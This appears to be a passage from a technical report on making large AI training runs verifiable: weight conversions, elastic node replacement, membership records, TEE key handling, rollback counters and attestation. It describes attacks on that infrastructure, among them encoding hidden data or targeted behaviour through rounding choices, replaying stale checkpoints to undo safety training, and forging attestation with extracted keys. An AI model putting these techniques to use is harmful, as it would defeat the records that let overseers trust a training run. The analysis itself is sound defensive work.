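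Tied weights are a single tensor shared by two parts of a model, typically the input embedding and the output layer. With pipeline parallelism, the first and last stages may each save a copy. The converter that Lian and colleagues describe keeps the first copy of any replicated tensor, so if a bug or an attacker has changed one copy, the result depends on which comes first. The platform should hash all the copies and stop the conversion if they differ. The configuration must also record that the two names refer to one tensor, or a later job could load them as separate tensors and let their values diverge during training.

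Some training state is not made of fixed-shape tensors. Each process may have its own random-number state, so when 64 processes become 32, there is no obvious way to carry over all 64. The configuration should include a rule for deriving the new states from the original seed and the step number. The data loader's buffers need a similar rule. *ByteCheckpoint* copies them unchanged if the number of data-parallel groups stays the same, and otherwise splits or merges them so that the job neither loses nor repeats data. A digest of the buffered samples in an agreed order can confirm that none changed, but the record should separately list which process received which samples.

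### When the values change

An exact conversion can be reversed to recover every original value. Moving, swapping and padding values are all exact, and so is changing weights from bfloat16 to 32-bit precision, which only adds zero bits to the end of each number. But the change in precision also changes the number type in the digest, so a verifier should convert both versions to 32 bits before comparing them.

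Converting weights from 32 bits to 16 loses information, because many 32-bit values round to the same 16-bit value and nobody can tell afterwards which one the model had. If the team in the example run rounds the weights when it exports them for release, the released weights can't have the same state digest as the step 10,000 checkpoint, even if everyone is honest.

If the verifier accepts small differences in the weights, an attacker can use them to hide data. Suppose the verifier accepts the nearest bfloat16 value either above or below each original weight. The attacker can then choose which way to round each weight, and each choice can encode one bit. A model with one trillion parameters offers almost a trillion such choices, enough to hide up to 125 GB of data.

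Those choices can also change how the model behaves. Suppose a neuron multiplies 8,192 inputs, each 1 or −1, by weights of about 0.02 and adds the results. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart. Ordinary rounding changes the sum by about 0.003, because most of the errors cancel out. An attacker who picks a particular input pattern can instead round every weight in the direction that increases the sum for that pattern, which changes it by about 0.5, roughly 160 times as much. That is large compared with the neuron's normal output of around 1.8, yet every weight would pass the verifier's test.

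A tolerance is usually unnecessary. Standard rounding is deterministic, so each 32-bit weight has exactly one correct 16-bit result. When segment C saves its final checkpoint, the control plane can round the weights itself and add a second state digest, for the 16-bit version, to the record. Anyone can then check that the released weights match that digest exactly, without access to the 32-bit checkpoint.

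Other lossy conversions are harder to predict. Some compression methods use sample data to decide how to round, and others round at random. The converter that Lian and colleagues describe also averages copies of a parameter if the GPUs updated them independently. These conversions need a signed record that includes the program, any sample data, the random seed and the order of additions, so that the verifier can repeat the calculation and check for an exact match.

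If repeating the whole conversion would take too much computation, the verifier can test random blocks, as long as each output block depends only on the corresponding input block. The developer supplies both versions of each sampled block, with the digests that link them to the signed state digests, and the verifier recomputes the output. If 1% of the blocks are wrong, 1,000 random checks will miss all of them about once in 23,000 attempts. But if an attacker changed only one of a million blocks, the same checks would miss it 99.9% of the time.

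## Replacing nodes and resizing while training continues

Some systems can replace a failed machine or resize a job without stopping it. The hardware changes, but the job reads no checkpoint from storage and no new segment starts, so the policy for chained records never compares digests. A single segment could last the whole run and finish with few of its original machines. Its record would still identify the first and last checkpoints correctly, but the hardware field would describe the hardware at only one moment.

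### How a group loses and gains a machine

Suppose segment A's 64 GPUs sit in eight hosts. Each host holds a full copy of the model and processes 128 of the 1,024 examples in each batch. In this version of the example, a host fails but the job survives:

1. Host 5 fails during step 3,201. The other seven wait for its gradients until a timeout expires.
2. The survivors report to a coordination service, which determines who is still present. They discard the unfinished step and rebuild their connections without host 5.
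3. The seven hosts repeat step 3,201 and continue training.
4. Meanwhile a spare machine, host 9, starts the training software and takes over host 5's role.
5. During step 3,230, host 9 copies the weights and optimizer values from its peers.
6. Host 9 contributes its first gradients in step 3,231.

Copying the state to a new host is difficult because the other hosts keep training. Salpekar and colleagues solve this in Meta's system, FT-HSDP, by letting the new host skip one step's work. Host 9 would fetch the state from the end of step 3,229 while the others calculate step 3,230. It would then contribute a gradient of zero, receive the combined gradient and apply it as the others do, leaving all eight hosts with the same state. The others would have to wait only if the copying took longer than a step.

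FT-HSDP removes and restarts a whole replica, a group of GPUs that together hold one copy of the model. PHOENIX, built by Xie and colleagues, instead replaces a single node with a spare, and the other nodes wait until the spare is ready. The spare gets its weights from healthy peers and its optimizer values from a recovery copy in a neighbouring node's memory. The job repeats at most one step and never trains with fewer machines.

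*ELASWAVE* (Kang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that continues training on the remaining machines when one is lost. It divides the missing machine's examples among the others, moves layers between groups of machines to balance the work, and raises the clock speed of the slowest chips if necessary.

Planned resizing can also avoid storage. *Direct Model State Migration for Elastic Training of Large Language Models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents ETC, which sends values directly from GPU to GPU. If a 16-layer model moves from four GPUs to two, the first GPU already holds layers 0 to 3, so it only needs to receive layers 4 to 7. ETC calculates the transfers from the old and new layouts. A verifier with the same software could repeat that calculation to find which machine should have received which values.

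### Test results

| System | Hardware in the tests | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| FT-HSDP | About 98,000 H100 GPUs, in one test | Estimated stall of 3 minutes per failure, compared with 10 for a full restart |
| PHOENIX | Up to 512 A100 GPUs | Recovery in under 40 seconds, compared with 150 for a restart |
| ElasWave | 96 Huawei Ascend 910B chips | Up to 1.6 times the throughput of TorchFT, which drops whole replicas |
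| ETC | Layouts of 8 to 64 GPUs | 2.33 to 6.37 times faster than the best combination of checkpoint methods |

The FT-HSDP test is by far the largest, but its headline total of three minutes of stalled training is partly a projection. After Salpekar and colleagues killed one of 12 replicas, training stalled for about three minutes, then for another 100 seconds when the replica returned. They attribute 90 seconds of the first stall to a power-control feature and a software bug. They had found solutions to both but had not repeated the test. The headline total seems to add up only if it assumes those fixes.

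The FT-HSDP paper estimates that the method would raise effective training time from 44% to 80%, assuming one failure every 18 minutes and a three-minute stall. With the stalls measured in the paper, the same calculation gives about 72%, which would still be a large improvement.

The smaller tests measure different parts of a recovery. ElasWave repaired its communication groups in 0.15 to 0.37 seconds on 8 to 64 chips, while rebuilding all of them took 12 to 16 seconds. ETC moved the state of a 32-billion-parameter model in 1.3 to 4.4 seconds, but that excludes rebuilding the communication groups, which takes about 3 seconds for 32 GPUs on the same cluster. PHOENIX's recovery time hardly depended on model size and rose from 17 to 30 seconds between 32 and 512 GPUs.

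None of these tests involved a malicious machine. Xie and colleagues explicitly leave silent data corruption to other tools. ElasWave's "Integrity Check" only confirms that the surviving machines hold enough data to rebuild the missing state.

### Whether the computation is still the declared one

The aim of getting the same results from a changing set of GPUs goes back to Li, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *EasyScale*. To show why it matters, they trained a small image classifier with two existing elastic systems, changing only the number of GPUs. The final overall accuracy varied by 0.6% with one system and 2.8% with the other, and accuracy on individual classes of images varied by up to 7.4% and 17.3% respectively.

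EasyScale gives each job a fixed number of logical workers. Each worker keeps its own share of the data, random-number state and place in the order in which gradients are added. If a job with four workers shrinks from four GPUs to two, each GPU runs two workers in turn. The goal is a model that is bit-for-bit identical to one trained on a fixed set of GPUs. When the new GPUs are a different type, the system must also make all GPUs calculate in the same way, which can slow training for some models.

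However, EasyScale saves a checkpoint and restarts whenever it resizes, and it only divides the data among GPUs, not the model. The newer systems avoid the restart and can handle larger models, but they guarantee less about the results. Four things can change:

| System | Batch size | Data assignment | Random numbers | Summation order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EasyScale | Same | Same for each logical worker | Same for each logical worker | Same |
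| PHOENIX | Same | The spare takes over the failed node's share | Restored from a copy in memory | Can change |
| ElasWave | Same | Survivors take over the missing share | Move with the examples and layers | Changes |
| ETC | Same in the test | Depends on the new layout | Not specified | Can change |
| FT-HSDP | Shrinks while a replica is missing | The missing replica's share waits for its return | Not specified | Changes |

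**Batch size.** This is the most serious of the four, because a smaller batch gives a noisier gradient. In the example, steps 3,201 to 3,230 would use only 896 examples each. Salpekar and colleagues require the job to use every batch exactly once, so host 9 would continue from host 5's position in the data. The run would therefore use 3,840 examples later than planned, and by step 10,000 it would have used 3.75 fewer batches than declared. A verifier could no longer work out the data range from the step count. FT-HSDP saves every GPU's data position in a small file at each step, and the platform could sign that file's digest.

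Salpekar and colleagues also recommend multiplying the learning rate by the square root of the share of replicas still present. With seven of eight hosts, the rate would fall by 6.5%. They tested the effect of missing replicas on 256 GPUs, using models with three billion active parameters. Even with two outages per 11,000 steps, each removing three replicas for 4,000 steps, the results fluctuated but returned to those of an uninterrupted run. The team acknowledges that it is questionable whether small tests like this predict what happens at full scale.

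**Data assignment.** Moving examples between machines does not change the intended calculation if every example still counts equally. Seven hosts cannot split host 5's 128 examples evenly, so five hosts would take 18 each and two would take 19. A simple average of the seven hosts' gradients would give some examples slightly too much weight. ElasWave corrects for this when it averages the gradients.

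**Random numbers.** If an example moves to another machine, dropout may use different random numbers for it. ElasWave therefore sends the original random state along with the example or layer. Kang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on eight chips and removing one. Sending the random state reduced the average difference in loss, compared with an uninterrupted run, from 0.2% to 0.045%. It also reduced the differences in accuracy on five benchmarks by 45% on average.

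The 78% figure therefore comes from one small fine-tuning job, although the paper's summary presents it alongside results from the 96-chip cluster. The benefit may be smaller for a model that trains without dropout. The remaining difference also shows that the two runs did not match bit for bit.

**Summation order.** As with averaged checkpoints, the order of addition affects rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. Adding from left to right rounds away each small number and gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total is then 1.01. FT-HSDP passes gradients around a ring of replicas, so removing a replica changes how the additions are grouped. Kang and colleagues found that this did not harm training, but it does change digests.

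The developer's plan determines whether the result is still the declared computation. Steps 3,201 to 3,230 break a plan that fixes the batch size at 1,024, but are allowed under one that accepts batches of at least 896 examples with a stated learning-rate rule. A plan that allows smaller batches should also say what happens to delayed examples, how random states move, and whether the order of additions may change. The verifier then needs to know which machines were present at each step.

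### A membership record

A membership record is a signed statement of which machines belong to the job, from which step, and how the platform checked each newcomer. The example needs two records, one for the removal of host 5 and one for the arrival of host 9. The second would contain:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Members | Hosts 1–4 and 6–9, with host 9 in host 5's role |
| Effective steps | Receives state during step 3,230; contributes from step 3,231 |
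| Newcomer check | Host 9's identity, the digest of its software, and the time and result of the check |
| Source of the state | The hosts that sent it, and its digest |
| Effect on training | 128 examples per host; normal learning rate |
| Reason | Replacement for host 5 |
| Previous record | Digest of the record that removed host 5 |

The record needs two steps because a new node can leak the model as soon as it receives the state, and can damage the model once it contributes gradients. The platform should therefore finish checking the node before any peer sends it state. The evidence can come from the node's hardware, if it supports attestation, or from the control plane. Checking a spare in advance saves time, but the result can go out of date. Reflection's warm spares, for example, run other jobs while they wait, so each needs another check when it joins.

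After step 3,230, all eight hosts should hold identical values, so the control plane can compare host 9's state digest with those of its peers. This comparison is less reliable for ElasWave's recovery copies. To save bandwidth, ElasWave sends only gradients to a neighbour, whose CPU repeats the optimizer's calculation. A CPU may round differently from an accelerator, so a copy could have a different digest even if nobody tampered with it.

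PHOENIX already keeps some of the necessary information. Its control plane handles one recovery at a time and stores each node's role, including which part of the state that node holds. It also requires all nodes to agree on the layout and each part of the state to have exactly one valid owner. A verifier could check both conditions if the platform signed this information at each change.

### A newcomer that sends false gradients

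Host 9 could pass its check and still send incorrect gradients if its hardware is faulty or someone compromises it later. The digests would not reveal this, because all eight hosts apply the same combined gradient and would end up with the same damaged state.

Averaging gradients across hosts offers limited protection. If host 9's gradient is 100 times as large as a normal one, it will outweigh the other seven combined. The job should limit the size of each host's gradient before adding them together, because limiting the combined gradient afterwards would shrink the honest part too. In a ring, each machine adds its gradient to a running total and passes it on, so a malicious machine can also alter what the others contributed.

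A short test could expose faulty hardware before it joins. Meta has a tool that trains deterministically on single servers and compares the resulting checkpoints to find machines that occasionally corrupt data. Host 9 could similarly run a few known steps and submit the digest of the result. A malicious machine could pass this test and cheat later. If host 9 did so, the membership record would still show that it could not have affected training before step 3,231, so the team could return to the step 3,000 checkpoint knowing that host 9 had not corrupted it.

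A false step number could do more harm than a false gradient. In FT-HSDP, each replica reports the next step it will train. Those with the highest number count as healthy, and the others copy their state. This rule is sensible for crashes, but a compromised replica could claim to be one step ahead and make all the others load its weights. The control plane could require two replicas to agree on the state before anyone copies it. Sometimes only one replica will have completed the latest step before a failure, and the job would then have to repeat that step, which takes about 20 seconds.

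### A departed machine that keeps a copy

The removal record shows that host 5 held the state up to step 3,200, but it cannot prove that host 5 deleted the state. Host 5 might not have failed, since a network fault can make a working machine time out, and an operator could cause such a fault deliberately.

In the example, one host has a complete copy of the model. In a larger job, a host usually holds only a small part, so a thief would need copies from many positions. FT-HSDP is an exception because it removes a whole replica at once. In Meta's test, a replica had 8,192 GPUs, which together hold a complete training state and could continue training on their own. That would create a hidden fork like segment D without anyone reading a checkpoint from storage.

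The platform should therefore record what happens to machines after they leave. If host 5 restarts, the control plane can sign evidence that the host loaded fresh software before its next job. If a machine never reappears, the verifier should treat its copy of the state as unaccounted for. If a replica with thousands of GPUs leaves, the verifier should also check what those GPUs did until they rejoined. Encrypting the state could limit what a departed machine can use, if the machine also loses access to the key.

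### Changes every few minutes

Membership can change often. According to Liu and colleagues, GPU jobs on the Aurora supercomputer started or ended 1.4 times per minute on average in January 2026. Each start or end can change the resources available to other jobs, although no single job has to react to all of them. Liu and colleagues also cite a 24-hour record of rented Amazon machines with 127 preemptions, about one every 11 minutes.

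With one failure every 18 minutes, a job like Meta's would lose and regain a replica 80 times a day. Recording each loss and each return would produce 160 membership records a day, or 9,600 in 60 days. A computer can check that many signatures in under a minute, and each record only needs to list what changed.

Checking new machines takes more GPU time than signing records. If each check delays a replica of 8,192 GPUs by one minute, 80 checks a day use up about 10,900 GPU-hours, or 0.5% of the cluster's capacity. Checking only the replacement machines while the rest of the replica restarts could avoid most of the delay.

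### Signing each change or a periodic summary

A platform could instead sign a summary with each checkpoint. FT-HSDP writes a checkpoint every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes, so this would cut signatures from 160 a day to 43. The saving is tiny, and the summary would come too late to stop an unchecked machine from receiving the model.

| | Signing each change | Signing a summary every 100 steps |
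|---|---|---|
| Unchecked newcomer | The platform can block it before it receives state | The verifier learns of it up to 33 minutes later |
| Machine that joins and leaves between checkpoints | Has its own records | Easy to leave out, since the group looks the same before and after |
| Crash of the control plane | Signed records survive in the log | Unsigned changes may be lost |
| Main cost | Admission depends on the signing service | The verifier has to trust the unsigned list of changes |

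Signing each change is better, but summaries still help detect missing records. Whenever the job saves a checkpoint, the control plane can log the number of membership changes so far and the digest of the latest membership record. If someone later withheld a record, the count would have a visible gap.

The platform also needs a rule for when the signing service is unavailable. FT-HSDP could continue with 11 of its 12 replicas and lose about 8% of its capacity until the service returns. PHOENIX needs a full set of machines, so it would have to wait or admit a new machine without a record. The plan should forbid admitting machines without a record, because an attacker could otherwise disable the signing service and then add a machine.

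## Carrying keys and encrypted state across restarts in confidential computing

Before a control plane admits a machine to a run, it needs evidence of what the machine is running. An operator with full control of the machine can make ordinary software report anything. A trusted execution environment (TEE) gets this evidence from the processor instead, and encrypts the job's memory so that the operator can't read or change the weights in it. But when the job stops, the keys in that memory are lost, and the next segment can't decrypt the checkpoints in storage until it gets a key from another source.

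### How a TEE proves what it runs

When a TEE starts, the processor hashes the software it loads to produce a measurement. A remote verifier then sends a random number, and the software in the TEE adds a public key it has just generated. The processor signs the measurement, the random number and the public key with an attestation key that the manufacturer has certified. The random number shows that the evidence is new, and the public key lets the verifier send secrets that only this TEE can decrypt.

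The measurement covers only what the processor hashed at launch. If the job later downloads its training code, someone has to add that code's digest to the evidence. Attestation also doesn't cover the data, so a TEE running the right program can still load the wrong checkpoint.

Intel's older technology, SGX, protects part of one application, called an enclave. Intel designed its newer one, TDX, to isolate whole virtual machines from the cloud provider's management software, which suits a training job better because the job needs fewer changes. The TDX virtual machine first requests a local report. An SGX enclave then turns this report into a signed "quote" that outsiders can check, according to the documentation for QEMU, a program that runs virtual machines. AMD's SEV-SNP also protects whole virtual machines. Its evidence is signed with either a key unique to the chip or one that AMD's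 key service issues, according to the Linux kernel's *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*.

NVIDIA's confidential GPUs, including the H100 and B200, must be paired with one of these CPU technologies. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the GPU driver runs inside a TDX or SEV-SNP virtual machine, which sends commands and data to the GPU over an encrypted channel. In this design, the CPU and GPU packages, including the GPU's own memory, are trusted, but nothing between them is.

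| | What it isolates | Evidence for outsiders | Source of storage keys | Built-in counter against old data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | Part of an application | Signed quote | Processor | Early versions only |
| Intel TDX | Virtual machine | Quote signed by an SGX enclave | Usually an outside service | No |
| AMD SEV-SNP | Virtual machine | Report signed with a chip key or an issued key | Processor or an outside service | No |
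| NVIDIA confidential GPU | Work on the GPU | GPU report, checked along with the CPU's | CPU side | Left to the CPU side |

### Why sealing fails when the machine changes

Sealing encrypts data with a key that the processor derives from a secret in the chip and the identity of the software. The processor derives the same key again only for matching software on the same chip. SGX lets a programmer tie the key either to one exact program or to any program from the same publisher. SEV-SNP lets a virtual machine request a derived key, which it can use in a similar way.

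Sealing data to one processor works well for a laptop that stores its own passwords, but not for a checkpoint that must remain readable after a hardware failure or a move to different hosts. In the example run, suppose segment B's eight hosts each seal their part of the step 5,000 checkpoint. If one host's processor fails permanently, its part is unreadable, and the run cannot continue from the other seven. If segment C starts on four different hosts, they cannot read any of the eight parts.

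Software updates cause a similar problem. If the key depends on the exact program, a security fix makes the old checkpoint unreadable even on the original machine. Tying the key to the publisher avoids this, but it lets any of the publisher's programs open the checkpoint, possibly including one with a known vulnerability.

The usual solution is to encrypt the checkpoint with an ordinary random key and store that key in a key service, which releases it to any machine that passes attestation. Sealing can still protect a copy on a host's local disk, as long as losing that copy doesn't matter.

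### A restart in eight steps

Suppose segment C is about to start on four hosts with eight GPUs each, and the conversion to 5,000* has finished. A restart that keeps the state encrypted and the chain of records intact could work like this:

1. The scheduler requests a new segment. The key service logs the request and sends each host a fresh random number.
2. Each host starts the approved software in a CPU TEE and generates a new key pair. It collects signed evidence from its eight GPUs and sets up an encrypted channel to each.
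3. The CPU's processor signs the host's measurement, the random number, the new public key and a digest of the GPU evidence. Signing them together stops someone from combining one host's CPU evidence with another's GPUs.
4. The key service checks the signatures and certificates, confirms that the manufacturer hasn't revoked any of them, and compares the measurements with the declared plan. It then encrypts the checkpoint key for each host's public key and sends it.
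5. The hosts request the digest of the run's current checkpoint from a freshness service, which signs its answer together with another random number. Without that number, an attacker could replay an old answer.
6. Each host reads its part of the checkpoint, compares it with that digest and decrypts it. All the hosts must agree on the digest before any of them loads the state.
7. One host, acting for the control plane, generates a signing key for the segment. The key service certifies it for this run, this input digest and this software. Training starts.
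8. At each save, the hosts encrypt and upload the new checkpoint. Once the upload is complete, the control plane signs its digest with the segment key, and the freshness service makes it the current one.

In the last step, the hosts upload the files before registering the digest. If they registered the digest first and crashed before the upload, the freshness service would require a checkpoint that doesn't exist. With the upload first, a crash between the two actions leaves an unregistered checkpoint in storage, and the previous checkpoint stays current. The run can continue from that one, losing up to 1,000 steps.

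A machine that joins mid-segment also needs steps 2 to 4, and the platform can put the result in its membership record.

The key service becomes a point of failure for the whole run, because no segment can start without it. The developer can run several copies, but they must all agree on which checkpoint is current and which software may receive the key.

### One run key or a key for each segment

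The protocol certifies a new signing key for every segment. A simpler design would create one signing key at step 0 and have the key service pass it to each new segment to sign its records.

| | One run key | One key per segment |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | The thief can sign false records for any part of the run | The thief can sign false records for one segment |
| Revocation | Every record becomes doubtful | The verifier rechecks one segment |
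| Software update | Old and new software can both use the key unless someone changes the release rules | Each certificate names the software that held the key |
| At a restart | The key leaves the service and enters another machine | The private key never leaves the TEE |
| What the verifier needs | One public key | The key service's public key and one certificate per segment |

The run key is more exposed when failures are more frequent. With Beam's 103 recoveries, the key would have been released up to 104 times, each time into the memory of a machine that might keep a copy. If someone stole the key on day 20, a verifier could no longer rely on signatures dated day 2 unless the log showed that the signed records existed before the theft.

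The update row matters for long runs. Suppose the team finds a security hole in the training software after segment B and installs a fix before C. With segment keys, the certificates show that A and B used the old version and C the new one, so an investigator knows which records to examine. With a run key, the team has to remove the old software from the key's release rules. If it forgets, an attacker can start the old version, which still passes attestation, and exploit the hole to take the key.

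Even with segment keys, the key service needs a long-lived key of its own to sign the certificates. Anyone who steals this key can certify false segments, but it is much easier to guard because it can stay in a dedicated hardware device and never enter a training machine.

Encryption keys can change with each segment. A host that left during one segment and kept its key could then read that segment's checkpoints but not those from later segments. The key service has to keep each old key for as long as an auditor might need the checkpoints it encrypts, since they can't be read without it.

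### An old checkpoint with a valid signature

Encryption hides a checkpoint's contents and a signature shows who produced it, but neither shows that it is the latest. An operator who has copied the encrypted checkpoint from step 4,000 can crash segment B at step 5,900 and present the copy as the latest checkpoint. The copy decrypts correctly, its signature is valid, and the TEE is running the approved software.

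According to *Rollbaccine* (2025), a study of storage for TEEs, a restarting application cannot tell this stale-state attack from a benign crash. The paper's example is a program that limits password guesses by keeping a count on disk. The attacker restores the old count after every few guesses and never reaches the limit.

Restoring an old checkpoint during training can undo whatever the developer did after it, such as safety training. It can also let an attacker choose among several outcomes. If training isn't bit-exact, each continuation from the same checkpoint ends slightly differently, so an operator who can observe the results can keep crashing the job and restoring that checkpoint until it gets a result it prefers. Repeated attempts are especially harmful if the training adds random noise to protect the people whose data it uses, because several updates from the same state with different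 noise reveal more about those people than one update does.

The chain of segment records is not enough to prevent this. It would accurately record that a segment started from step 4,000, but an ordinary training rollback would produce the same kind of record. A verifier could find the jump later, but the TEE needs to refuse the checkpoint before training starts.

### Counters that only go up

The basic defence against stale checkpoints is a monotonic counter, a number in protected hardware that anyone with permission can increase but nobody can decrease. The program raises the counter at each save and stores the new value in the signed checkpoint. At a restart, it compares the stored value with the counter. If the counter is at 5 and the checkpoint contains 4, the checkpoint is stale.

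Early versions of SGX offered trusted counters. *ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) measured 80 to 250 milliseconds per increment and found that the memory storing the counters wore out after about 1.05 million writes. Reinstalling Intel's platform software or removing a battery from the computer deleted all the counters. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2025) notes that TDX and SEV have no trusted counters and suggests adding a trusted platform module (TPM, a separate security chip), another hardware security device or a counter service.

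A training run saves so rarely that speed and wear don't matter much, though most of this literature treats them as the main obstacles and *CRISP* (2024) calls the SGX counters impractical for those reasons. The protected memory in a TPM can typically be written about 100,000 times. That is enough for more than three years if the run saves every 100 steps and each step takes 10 seconds. Wear would be a problem only for a job that registers every step, which would use up the memory in under 12 days.

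The bigger obstacle is that a hardware counter stays with its machine. As *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) points out, a program can't stop on one server and continue on another with the same counter, so moving it requires a protocol and a trusted party. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) describes one way to do this. The old machine sends its counter value with the program's state, and the new machine adds that value to its own counter, which starts at zero. This works for a planned move but not after a crash, when the old machine can no longer send the value.

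### Memoir, ROTE and Nimble

*Memoir* (Parno, Lorch and colleagues, 2011) solves a different problem that counters cause. If a computer raises its counter and crashes before saving the matching state, every state on disk looks stale and the program can never start again. Memoir instead keeps a short summary of all the requests the program has received. After a crash, the program can resume from the previous state, but only to repeat the request it was handling. A deterministic program will give the same answer as before, so an attacker who forces a repetition learns nothing new.

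Machine-checked proofs support Memoir's safety guarantee. Memoir added 76 milliseconds to each request. A variant that writes to protected memory less often saved 17 of those milliseconds, but it needs a backup power supply because it can't handle a sudden power failure.

By the same logic, an attacker gains nothing new when segment B repeats steps 3,001 to 3,200, as long as training is bit-exact. Many GPU jobs aren't bit-exact, and Memoir doesn't support multithreaded programs, so Memoir would suit the small key service better than the training job.

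ROTE spreads the counter over a group of machines. When a program saves its state, the other machines store the new counter value in their enclaves, and after a restart they report what they remember. To tolerate f compromised machines and u unreachable ones, the group needs:

```
n = f + 2u + 1 machines, of which f + u + 1 must answer
```

Tolerating one compromised machine and two unreachable ones requires six machines and answers from four of them. Any two sets of four share at least two machines. At most one of those is compromised, so at least one honest machine that saw the latest update also answers after the restart.

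Matetic and colleagues show that an attacker can defeat the scheme only by resetting the whole group to its initial state. This guarantee is strong if different organizations own the machines, but an operator who owns all of them can switch them all off. A training run should therefore keep part of the group at another site. An update took 1 to 2 milliseconds on a local network and would take longer between sites, but even a full second is negligible for a save that happens every few hours.

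Nimble, which Microsoft researchers presented in 2023, is designed for cloud services and replaces the counter with an append-only list. Small programs in TEEs, called endorsers, keep the digest of the latest entry in memory and sign it along with a random number from the requester. An endorser that restarts loses the digest and can't simply rejoin, so Nimble has a procedure for replacing endorsers without losing the latest entry. Nimble fits the restart protocol well because the list can contain checkpoint digests and doesn't depend on any training machine surviving.

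| | What it guarantees | Cost | Main difficulty for a training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGX counter | An old state has too low a number | 80–250 ms per increase | Stays on one machine |
| Memoir | A program resumes from its latest state or repeats the same request | 76 ms per request | Needs a deterministic program |
| ROTE | An old state is detectable unless the whole group resets | 1–2 ms per update on a local network | One operator may control the whole group |

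The freshness service's own database also needs protection, because an attacker who restores an old copy of it can make an old checkpoint look current. PALÆMON, the key service in *Trust Management as a Service* (2020), stores a version number in its encrypted database, compares it with a hardware counter at startup, and exits if they differ. It then raises the counter before accepting any requests, so any copy of the database made before PALÆMON updates the stored number will fail this check. The counter lasts much longer because PALÆMON raises it at startup rather than at every request.

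None of these mechanisms alone stops two groups of machines from loading the same current checkpoint, since both would pass attestation and have the newest state. *A Last-Level Defense for Application Integrity and Confidentiality* (Fernandez, Brito and colleagues, 2023) limits the number of running copies with leases, which are permissions that expire unless the holder renews them. The key service could give each run a single lease and wait for it to expire before starting a replacement segment. With a five-minute lease, Beam's 103 recoveries would have added at most 8.6 hours of waiting, or 1.6% of its pretraining time.

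### When going back is legitimate

A strict freshness check would also have blocked the example run's training rollback from step 6,000 to step 5,000. Switching off the check for this one restart would be a poor solution, because an attacker could wait for that moment and supply a checkpoint of their choice.

Burke and colleagues built a system called Rebound that handles this by recording a rollback as a new step forward. The counter still goes up, but the new entry contains the digest of an old state, a pointer to the entry where that state first appeared, and the reason. Applied to the example run, the entries would be:

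| Counter | Event | Current state |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Segment A saves | 3,000 |
| 5 | Recovery after A's crash | 3,000 |
| 6 | Segment B saves | 4,000 |
| 7 | Segment B saves | 5,000 |
| 8 | Segment B saves | 6,000 (B) |
| 9 | Authorized training rollback to entry 7, after a loss spike | 5,000 |
| 10 | Conversion for 32 GPUs | 5,000* |
| 11 | Segment C saves | 6,000 (C) |

The counter skips 4 because Rebound raises it by two after every crash, a rule that comes from an earlier system called Ariadne. An attacker might crash the job while it is preparing entry 4 and keep the unfinished version. Once the counter is at 5, nothing labelled 4 can become current.

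In a stale-state attack on segment C, the attacker would present the step 4,000 files without an entry that makes them current, so the check would fail. A dishonest employee with the right permissions could create such an entry, but doing so would leave a permanent record. Burke and colleagues let the user decide who may authorize a rollback. For a training run, two people's signatures and a stated reason would be a sensible minimum.

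The list of old checkpoints needs protection too. If the team uses an ordinary folder listing to choose which checkpoint to restore, an attacker can substitute an old listing, with matching old signatures, in which a since-rejected checkpoint still looks acceptable. Rebound therefore signs the history, the log and the current state together under the latest counter value, and permanently marks rejected versions. If the team marked checkpoint 6,000 (B) this way, no restart script could resume the abandoned branch by mistake.

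Burke and colleagues tested Rebound on software releases, not training. Rebound added less than a second to simple builds and less than 5% to complex ones. After 100 releases, an operation took 0.5 to 1 second per object. If that also held for ByteDance's largest checkpoints, registering their 26,880 files one at a time would take at least 3.7 hours. A training platform should therefore register one root digest per checkpoint.

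### What encryption between GPUs costs

Lee and colleagues measured how much confidential computing slows training on several GPUs. With four GPUs, each step took on average 8.68 times as long as without protection. For GPT-2-XL, which Gan and Ghodsi also used in their tests, a step took 41.6 times as long.

Most of the delay comes from the GPUs exchanging gradients. They usually pass the gradients around a ring, first to add them up and then to distribute the totals. With N GPUs, this takes 2(N − 1) rounds, so 6 for four GPUs and 126 for 64. In every round, each GPU has to encrypt what it sends, decrypt what it receives, and create and check a tag that reveals tampering. A GPU can encrypt many blocks at once, but it has to calculate the tag in sequence.

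PyTorch makes this worse by sending gradients in many small batches so that communication overlaps with computation. This saves time without encryption, but once messages are encrypted, the fixed overhead of each one dominates. Lee and colleagues increased the batch size, and GPT-2-XL on four GPUs then took 3.03 times as long as without protection. At that rate, Beam's 21.9 days of pretraining would have taken 66 days.

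That is only an illustration, because four GPUs and a small model are not a sound basis for extrapolating to 6,144 GPUs. Lee and colleagues tested only data parallelism, and larger runs also split the model itself, which changes how the GPUs communicate. NVIDIA advertises that its newer Blackwell GPUs encrypt the links between GPUs in hardware with almost no loss of speed. If that holds in large training runs, the main slowdown that Lee and colleagues found would mostly disappear. A developer should measure the slowdown on its own hardware before promising a verifier that a whole run will use confidential GPUs.

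Protecting only the key service, the freshness service and the control plane adds much less overhead, since none of them exchanges gradients. The records would then have trustworthy signatures and an enforced order, but the operator could still read or change the weights during training.

### Stolen attestation keys

All of this relies on the attestation key staying inside the processor. In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech published an attack called TEE.fail, which extracts these keys from Intel and AMD servers with current DDR5 memory. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the equipment costs under $1,000 and that the researchers extracted keys even from fully updated machines. With those keys, they could run AI workloads outside any TEE and still pass attestation for NVIDIA's confidential GPUs.

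The attack requires physical access to the server, according to SecurityWeek. A thief with only a stolen password, or an employee who can only launch jobs, can't carry it out. The infrastructure operator and a developer with its own data centre always have physical access, and they are the two attackers the TEE was most supposed to protect against.

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, reports that researchers forged a TDX quote with a nonsensical measurement and that the quote passed verification at Intel's highest trust level. According to the post, Intel and AMD consider such physical attacks out of scope for their products, and a firmware update can't fix the memory encryption.

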